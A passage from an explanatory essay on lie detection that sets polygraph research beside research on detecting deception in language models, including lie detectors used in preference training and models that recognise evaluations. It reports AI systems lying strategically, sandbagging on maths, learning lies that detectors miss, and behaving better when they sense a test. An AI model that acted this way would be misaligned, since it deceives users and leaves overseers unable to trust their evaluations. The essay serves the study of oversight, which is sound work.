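a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random, a program that is right 80 percent of the time will have a measured accuracy of 74 percent. But if the errors follow a pattern, the program can learn that pattern. Suppose people label hotel reviews as fake when the reviews sound too enthusiastic, and are right only 54 percent of the time. A program that learned to spot enthusiasm might agree with 90 percent of their labels. The researcher would report an accuracy of 90 percent, but if the disagreements were unrelated to whether the labels were correct, the program would classify only 53 percent of the reviews correctly.

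Loconte and colleagues describe the same trade-off polygraph researchers face. Statements from trials and websites include lies people told for their own reasons, but researchers often can't verify which statements are true. Statements from experiments are easier to verify but may not resemble those lies.

### What a trained model believes

A developer can train a language model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. Training may instead have changed its belief, in which case it is sincere but wrong, or taught it to produce certain words in response to certain questions, without any sense that they are false. The model would give the same answer in all three cases.

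Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this uncertainty is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may intend to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see whether it changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a researcher has to learn how a model behaves when circumstances change, because a single answer fits several explanations.

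Another problem with instructing a model to lie is that it may only be playing a role. In one scenario from a public honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, which the benchmark would count as dishonest, but it also described its own ramrod posture and racing adrenaline, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

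Instructions can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. When they gave Gemini less plausible roles and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be wrong.

Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and find each useful but insufficient. Researchers can produce examples more easily if they look for any statement the model believes to be false, instead of strategic deception, but they still need to know what the model believes. The model's written reasoning can reveal an intention to deceive, but a researcher who relies on it will label as honest any deception that doesn't appear there. A detector could then score well by recognising only deception that the model had put into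 words.

They also suggest studying AI agents, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of belief than a second statement. But an agent that misreports its actions may have lost track of them, so the researcher still has to rule out a mistake.

They accept that a reliable deception detector may be possible, but argue that nobody could currently demonstrate its reliability. A developer would need such a demonstration before delaying a product because of an alarm. The argument seems right for strategic deception. It is less of a problem for simple lies about well-known facts, because a model that usually gives the correct answer has probably not forgotten it when it gives a wrong one.

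### Checking for hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. For another three, the developers had tried to show that the models internally represented the secret, but learned response patterns could also explain the results. For example, some models gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data. They might have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

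The strongest evidence came from models trained to assume that the user was a man or a woman and to deny assuming this, because the assumption also affected their answers to other questions. But the survey found that none of the seven families met the standard for confident claims about a model's beliefs.

This makes earlier test results hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher labels 100 false denials as lies, but the model sincerely believes 50 of them. A detector that flags 80 percent of real lies and almost no sincere statements will appear to catch only about 40 percent of the lies. A good result can also mislead, because the detector may have recognised a trained reflex rather than a lie.

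For their own June 2026 study, Cooney and colleagues used two checks. The first kept only answers whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so a model might have been imitating the examples as well.

They therefore gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where "I went" is *je suis allé* for a man and *je suis allée* for a woman. On tasks like this, in 60 percent of cases the models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender they had been trained to assume, compared with 78 percent for those based on the newer Qwen 3.6. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman still assumed a man 23 percent of the time. The models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned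 about doing badly on 94 percent of unfamiliar problems, some of which were disguised as word puzzles.

A model can score below 100 percent and still hold the belief, because it can often give an acceptable translation without using that belief. The results are good evidence that these models had learned more than a reflex. But the researchers reported this second check only for the gender and maths models. For the other four kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, the evidence is mainly the chain of thought.

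The first check can greatly exaggerate the accuracy of a detector that also reads the chain of thought. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge model catches 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40, so its true sensitivity is 58 percent. If the researchers discard the 40 lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal, the judge appears to catch 90 percent. Relying on confessions biases polygraph studies in the same way, by removing the lies that the test is most likely to miss.

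### The circularity

Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies they have already detected by some other method. Tests therefore leave out the lies that no method can reveal, which might be the most dangerous ones.

The tests still have some value, because a slow check of a model's beliefs can be used to judge a quick one, just as doctors use a biopsy to judge a mammogram. The two methods should rely on different evidence, which is why Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in the model's reasoning and then tested most of their detectors on its final answer. But they point out that a belief one method can detect may also be easier for others to detect, and nobody knows how large this effect is.

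Researchers can also supply the belief themselves by putting a plausible fact, such as a customer's account balance, in the model's instructions. They can then usually assume that the model takes the fact to be true. This method is the closest equivalent to a mock crime, and it has the same weakness, because a lie that researchers set up may differ from one that a model learned to tell in ordinary training.

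Suppose the slow check can confirm 70 percent of a model's lies, and a detector catches 80 percent of those. The detector's true sensitivity could be as low as 56 percent, if it misses all of the unconfirmed lies, or as high as 86 percent, if it catches them all. In practice the range is even less certain, because researchers can't know what share of lies the check confirms without counting the ones it missed.

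## What happens when the subject adapts to the test

Most accuracy figures for tests on people come from subjects who had no training in beating the test. A liar who learns what the tester is looking for can try to hide it, and the test may then catch far fewer lies than it did in the published studies.

### How a signal loses its information

Suppose that 70 percent of liars and 30 percent of honest people hesitate before answering, and that half of the subjects are lying. Hesitation then raises the probability of a lie from 50 to 70 percent, and a prompt answer lowers it to 30 percent. A liar who learns this can look 40 percentage points less suspicious by answering promptly. The table shows what happens as more liars do this while honest people behave as before.

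| Liars who hesitate | Chance of a lie after a hesitation | Chance of a lie after a prompt answer | Information per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.119 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 42% | 0.030 |
| 40% | 57% | 46% | 0.008 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 25% | 56% | 0.047 |

When liars hesitate exactly as often as honest people, the mutual information between hesitation and lying is zero. A tester who still uses the original figures will put the chance of a lie at 70 percent after a hesitation, when it is really 50 percent. In the last row, liars have overcorrected and hesitate less often than honest people, so a prompt answer is weak evidence of lying. A tester has to measure the rates again to use this evidence.

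As liars adapt, the gap between the two middle columns shrinks, so they gain less from adapting further. If answering promptly is as much trouble to a liar as 21 points of extra suspicion, liars will stop adapting when half of them still hesitate, and the signal will keep about a quarter of its original information. If answering promptly is no trouble, they will keep adapting until the signal carries no information.

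Some signals are hard to fake even for a liar who knows how the test works. Anna may know that Ben asks about small local events and still not know that the bridge in Whitby was shut. But if she learns that he will ask about the bridge, she can look up the answer in advance.

### Why better detection can lead to more lying

The economists Ederer and Min (2022) conclude in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* that when listeners can detect some lies, a speaker may lie more often as detection improves.

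Suppose a used-car dealer has 100 cars, of which 30 are sound, and that customers buy a car only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. The dealer settles on a rate of lying, which customers know, and they detect each lie with probability q. Up to a certain value of q, the dealer does best by calling every sound car sound and lying about this share of the faulty ones:

share = [μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))] / (1 − q)

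Here μ is the share of cars that are sound (0.3) and t is the probability at which customers will buy (0.5). If customers can't detect lies, the dealer calls 30 of the 70 faulty cars sound and sells 60 cars in all. If they detect half of the lies, he doubles the number he tells, calling 60 faulty cars sound. Customers catch 30 of these lies, but he still sells 60 cars, half of them faulty, so customers are no better off.

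Once customers detect more than 57 percent of lies, the dealer can no longer compensate by lying more, because he already lies about every faulty car. When they detect 80 percent, his sales fall to about 47 cars. At that rate, his best strategy includes calling some sound cars faulty, so that customers can't rule out a car just because he calls it faulty.

The model assumes that the dealer can commit to a rate of lying, though Ederer and Min find that the main results hold even if he can commit only partly. The model also assumes that a detected lie costs him only the sale. In Ioannidis and colleagues' model of precise and vague alibis, exposure brings an extra penalty, and better checks reduce the number of precise lies. A suspect who could go to prison for a false alibi is closer to that case, while an advertiser who only has to withdraw a false claim is closer to the dealer.

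### Polygraph countermeasures

A subject can deliberately change every bodily measure that the polygraph records. The National Research Council concluded that under some laboratory conditions, certain countermeasures apparently enable a liar to pass. It could not say whether they would also fool an examiner trained to look for them. It found no research on whether innocent people could use countermeasures to improve their chances of passing. Classified studies may exist, but the Council had no access to them.

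The Council was most concerned about major security threats, such as trained spies, who have the strongest reasons to learn countermeasures and the resources to learn them well. Its example has 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If five of those spies trained until they failed the test only as often as loyal employees do, the test at its sensitive threshold would catch about 5 spies instead of 8, while just as many loyal employees would fail, and the spies it missed would probably be the most dangerous ones.

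Countermeasures can also make tests for hidden knowledge less accurate, though not useless. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) reviews several experiments in which countermeasures made the skin response less informative, although breathing was less affected in some of them. In all of the experiments, guilty participants still reacted more strongly to the critical details than innocent people who didn't know those details.

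Most of those experiments told participants which countermeasure to use and when, whereas a real suspect decides for himself. Elaad and Zvi therefore let 120 students playing murderers use a countermeasure as often as they liked. Students who scored higher on narcissism or thought they were better liars used it more. The results conflicted on whether using it more changed the students' reactions to the critical details. The experimenters could also see the countermeasure, so the study can't show how well examiners would notice a hidden one.

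### The dispute over repeated testing

A subject who takes the same test every few months may learn to beat it without training. In the CREST debate, Aldert Vrij objected to the repeated polygraph tests that British sex offenders take. He said that even Charles Honts, a leading defender of the comparison question test, advises against testing people repeatedly.

Don Grubin replied with figures from more than ten years of compulsory testing. Offenders disclosed something new in about 66 percent of first tests and 60 percent of retests, so disclosures had hardly declined. Examiners in his programme suspect countermeasures in about 5 percent of sex offenders' tests. The rate appears to be much higher among the terrorist offenders they also test. He accepted that examiners probably miss some cases but believed they catch most.

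The 5 percent figure includes only the countermeasures that examiners noticed, so it would miss offenders skilled enough to hide them. The disclosure rates show that offenders keep talking, but not whether they are getting better at hiding what matters most. Grubin also said that offenders who fail have become less likely to disclose something afterwards. They may have less left to hide, or they may have learned that a failed test can't prove anything. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same people several times about facts already known to the researchers.

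### Rewriting a lie so that it passes

Programs that classify written statements have the same weakness, which is easier to measure because a program applies the same rule every time. For *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues trained a classifier on true and invented personal stories. It was right 78 percent of the time on new stories and had an AUROC of 0.86. They then asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to change the classifier's verdict by rewriting stories while keeping their meaning and approximate length. Each had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.

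| Rewritten by | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

The language model was much better at disguising lies, yet it reduced the AUROC less. It made lies sound true but could hardly make truths sound false, so truths still tended to score as more truthful than lies. However, the classifier caught only 9 percent of the lies because the rest had crossed its threshold. The tester could recover some of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold, but only after learning that subjects were rewriting their statements.

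A real liar would seldom see the classifier's scores, but 53.8 percent of lies passed as true after the language model's first attempt, before it had received any feedback. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4 percent of lies passed. Some of these may have passed because the researchers had picked stories that the classifier judged correctly with at least 80 percent confidence, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again. The instruction to make a lie sound true added another 18 percentage points.

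If the classifier is 78 percent accurate on both lies and truths, its verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. Suppose every liar has a language model rewrite the statement once, and 53.8 percent of the lies that the classifier would have caught now pass. The classifier then catches only 36 percent of lies, and the ratio falls to about 1.6, not much better than an unaided human judge's. The experiment tested only one classifier, so others may be harder to fool.

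### Lie detectors in AI training

An AI system can adapt without learning how the test works, because training rewards any answer that passes. Suppose a developer pays people to rate a model's answers and trains the model to give answers they rate highly. The training then rewards lies that sound good to the raters. The developer could use a lie detector to send suspicious answers to experts who would recognize the lies. The model might then learn to be honest, or to tell lies that the detector misses.

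*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* investigated when each of these happens. In the experiment, a model received some confidential facts, such as an incident at a company, and had to answer a question about them. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that it caught −1 point. If the detector catches a share s of lies at random, the average value of a lie is

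2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

On average, lying earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. In practice, models learned to lie even when it caught far more. With a training method that lets a model try out its own answers, models lied more than 85 percent of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 75 percent of lies. This is probably because detectors consistently miss certain kinds of lies. A model that finds one of these kinds earns 2 points every time it uses it, however many other lies the detector catches.

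Training with detectors that caught more than 90 percent of lies generally produced honest models, because the training then contained few examples of successful lies. It also helped to train models on a fixed set of answers instead of letting them try out their own. Models trained this way lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. A penalty for drifting away from the original, mostly honest model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while a weak one left about 90 percent of answers as undetected lies.

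### Does the problem grow with the size of the model?

A larger model might be better at finding lies that the detector misses, but its lies might also be easier to detect from its activations. In July 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested this with five Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six smaller Qwen models. Each model had a detector trained on its own activations. The researchers set the same limit on how far training could change each model, so that differences in the results would be due mainly to size.

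With detectors that caught 99 percent of lies before training, 34 percent of the smallest Llama model's answers after training were undetected lies, compared with 14 percent of the largest model's. These figures depend on the detection threshold, which the researchers fixed at one strict setting for every trained model. A looser threshold might have caught more of these lies but raised more false alarms.

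Larger models lied less mainly because they were more honest to begin with. Larger versions of the program that scored the answers in training were better at rewarding undetected lies, at least with weaker detectors. The trend towards honesty was reliable for Llama only when the detector caught at least 80 percent of lies. The researchers had enough computing power for only a few runs of the largest model.

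False alarms were a bigger practical problem. When the researchers trained the detector on one set of questions and used it on another, it flagged more than 30 percent of the Qwen models' truthful answers while catching 90 percent of lies. For one Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful ones at its most sensitive settings. A developer who wants a sensitive detector therefore needs to train it on examples that closely match the model's own answers.

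The favourable trend may not hold for lies about a model's own goals, since all the lies in the study contradicted facts in the conversation. It also may not hold if developers train directly against the detector. The study used the detector only to help rate answers, and it cites other work in which models learned to evade a detector whose score directly determined their reward. The study did not test models that write out their reasoning.

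### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass without defeating any particular signal, by being honest during tests and lying at other times. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models and found that every model internally distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within months from near zero to close to that of American models.

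A model that recognizes a test could look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it knows that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which this had little effect on openly available reasoning models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention a test, and reading their chain of thought would not reveal this.

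One reason for the mixed results may be that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test substantially improved its results if that purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

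This may also explain an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, the model's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured. peralice calls the result, which comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, very tentative.

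If lying followed the same pattern, a tester would underestimate the base rate. Suppose a detector is 10 times as likely to flag a lie as a truthful answer (a likelihood ratio of 10). At a base rate of 7 percent, measured in tests, a flagged answer has a 43 percent chance of being a lie. If the base rate in ordinary use is 34 percent, that chance is 84 percent.

Developers measure how often models recognize tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the report gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.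 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

### What a tester can do

A developer can keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check the trained model. That detector should rely on a different kind of evidence from the detectors used in training, such as a record of what the model did. In the July 2026 study, retraining the same kind of probe on the trained models' activations left the rate of undetected lies about the same, so a new detector of the same kind may add little.

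A held-out detector also loses its value if the developer keeps training new versions until one passes. If each dishonest version independently has a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67 percent. The developer should record how many versions failed and treat repeated failures as evidence about the one that passed.

Varying the questions makes preparation harder. Suppose Ben has 20 questions about Whitby that only a visitor could answer, and a liar has time to look up five answers. If Ben always asks the same three, the liar can prepare for all of them. If he picks three at random each time, her chance of having prepared for all three is 10/1,140, or about 1 percent. Varying the questions doesn't help against a countermeasure that works on every question, such as controlling a bodily reaction, or against a model that recognizes tests in general. For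 such a model, a tester should also check its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Finally, testers should measure accuracy again on subjects who know the test and want to beat it. In a mock crime, researchers could explain the test to half of the guilty participants and pay them for passing. Measuring this is harder with AI systems. Smith and colleagues observe that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, so asking them whether they lied works better than it would on a more determined liar. Researchers can train a model to conceal its lies, but that makes it harder to confirm that the model still believes the truth.

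The results should give separate figures for prepared and unprepared liars. Suppose a test flags 16 percent of honest people, 80 percent of unprepared liars and 40 percent of prepared ones. A failed test then has a likelihood ratio of 5 if no liars have prepared and 2.5 if all of them have. A passed test has a ratio of 0.24 if none have prepared and 0.71 if all have, so it is much weaker evidence of honesty when the subject had the time and a reason to prepare.
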